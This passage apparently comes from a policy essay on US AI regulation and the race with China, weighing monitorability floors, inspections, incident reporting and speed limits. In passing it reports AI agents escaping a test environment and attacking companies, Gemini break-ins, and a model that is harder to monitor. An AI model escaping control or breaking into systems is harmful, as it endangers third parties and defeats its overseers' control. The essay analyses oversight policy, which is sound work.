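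None of this limits what a developer may build. The incident channel could still be useful if the two countries are in a stag hunt, where each would hold back if it trusted the other to do so. Elon Musk has suggested going further, with leading US companies and three or four Chinese ones testing each other's models before release. Such tests would give both sides better information than a diplomatic channel could, but each company would have to let its rivals examine its unreleased models.

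### Does deregulation keep a country ahead?

Fear of losing to China has already weakened US oversight. In May 2026, Trump cancelled the signing of an order on early government access to new models because he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", as Fortune (2026) reports. He signed a lighter version in June. Under that version, companies would share their models voluntarily and the government's review would take 30 days instead of 90, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has also opposed state laws on frontier AI.

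Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that giving up safety rules to win the AI race is self-defeating. A country that does this has to assume that its lead will last, that the rules would have slowed it down a lot, and that getting ahead without them makes it more secure. Abiri thinks all three assumptions are false.

He points out that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. How Chinese developers catch up also matters. Suppose they need six months to copy each new US model. If a US company skips a month of testing, its model comes out a month earlier, but so does the copy, and the lead is still six months. The lead grows by a month only if Chinese developers work independently. They seem to do some copying and some independent work, so skipping a month of testing probably adds less than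 a month to the lead.

A developer would most need to know whether it could control its AI systems if they began to improve themselves quickly, which is also when even a short lead over competitors could be decisive.

Abiri's claim that rules needn't slow developers is more convincing for some rules than for others. He notes that environmental standards didn't ruin the car industry, and cites research finding that such rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. Requiring incident reports and better security may well have similarly small effects. But a 60-day wait before using a new model for research is meant to slow the developer down. Requiring people to review automated research could also take up a lot of the time that automation saves.

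The security risks he lists are cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, biological weapons later, and eventually AI that nobody can control. A country that deregulates is exposed to all of these risks from its own developers as well as its rivals'. For example, when OpenAI's agents escaped in July, they attacked a company based in New York.

Abiri needs these points to show that a country would do better to keep its rules even if its rival dropped its own. Showing that both countries lose from a race isn't enough, because in a prisoner's dilemma both players do badly, yet each still gains by defecting. He makes a good case for this when the rules slow developers only a little. For a long pause, the answer depends on how quickly the rival could catch up alone, which his evidence about copying can't establish.

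### Decisions that a rule could have changed

The federal bills weren't in force in 2026, but it is possible to ask what they would have done if they had been.

| Decision in 2026 | Rule most likely to have changed it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra although it was harder to monitor | A floor on monitorability |
| OpenAI tested dangerous agents in an insecure environment | Outside inspection of internal work |
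| Google disclosed Gemini's May break-ins only in September | Compulsory incident reports |
| Anthropic chose a 14-day wait before using new models for capability research | A speed limit for all developers |
| Anthropic dropped its promise to pause | A floor for its close rivals |

Disclosure rules would have made no difference to Astra's release, because OpenAI published the unflattering figures anyway. FRONTIER's emergency orders wouldn't have applied either. SAFE's power to require human oversight could have applied if regulators had used it to set a minimum monitorability score.

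Such a minimum standard needn't have kept Astra off the market. The gap between Astra and its predecessor narrowed when Astra reasoned at length, so OpenAI might have met the standard by making it do so. Customers would have paid more and waited longer, but OpenAI would have had less reason to fear losing customers if rivals had to meet the same standard. If Astra had still fallen short, the standard would have left customers with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was easier to monitor but behaved worse.

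Inspectors with access to internal systems might have noticed the weak test environment before the attack on Hugging Face. Both SAFE and the revised version of FRONTIER would provide such inspectors. But a company could argue that a security test isn't internal use, so the law would have to cover tests explicitly. Stronger liability might also have made OpenAI more careful, but only if its leaders had thought such an attack was likely.

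Of these changes, incident reporting has the clearest effect. FRONTIER's July version counts loss of control as a critical incident even if no one is hurt. It would probably have made Google report Gemini's break-ins to the government much sooner, and made OpenAI report many of the incidents that California says the company hadn't made public. Rivals and regulators could then have learned from those failures before July. Reporting would have taken little away from either company's products, so a reporting duty is easier to pass than a floor or a speed limit.

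A speed limit would almost certainly have lengthened Anthropic's 14-day wait, since Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. It would have affected OpenAI more, which is automating AI research because its leaders think they can't stay at the frontier otherwise. That reason would have been much weaker if the same limit had applied to Anthropic and Google.

Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause, saying that it made little sense to stop alone while competitors went ahead. Under a minimum standard for US developers, it could not have used its closest rivals to make that argument. It could still have pointed to Chinese developers, but if they were six to seven months behind, as ChinaTalk estimates, Anthropic could have paused for a few weeks and stayed ahead of them.
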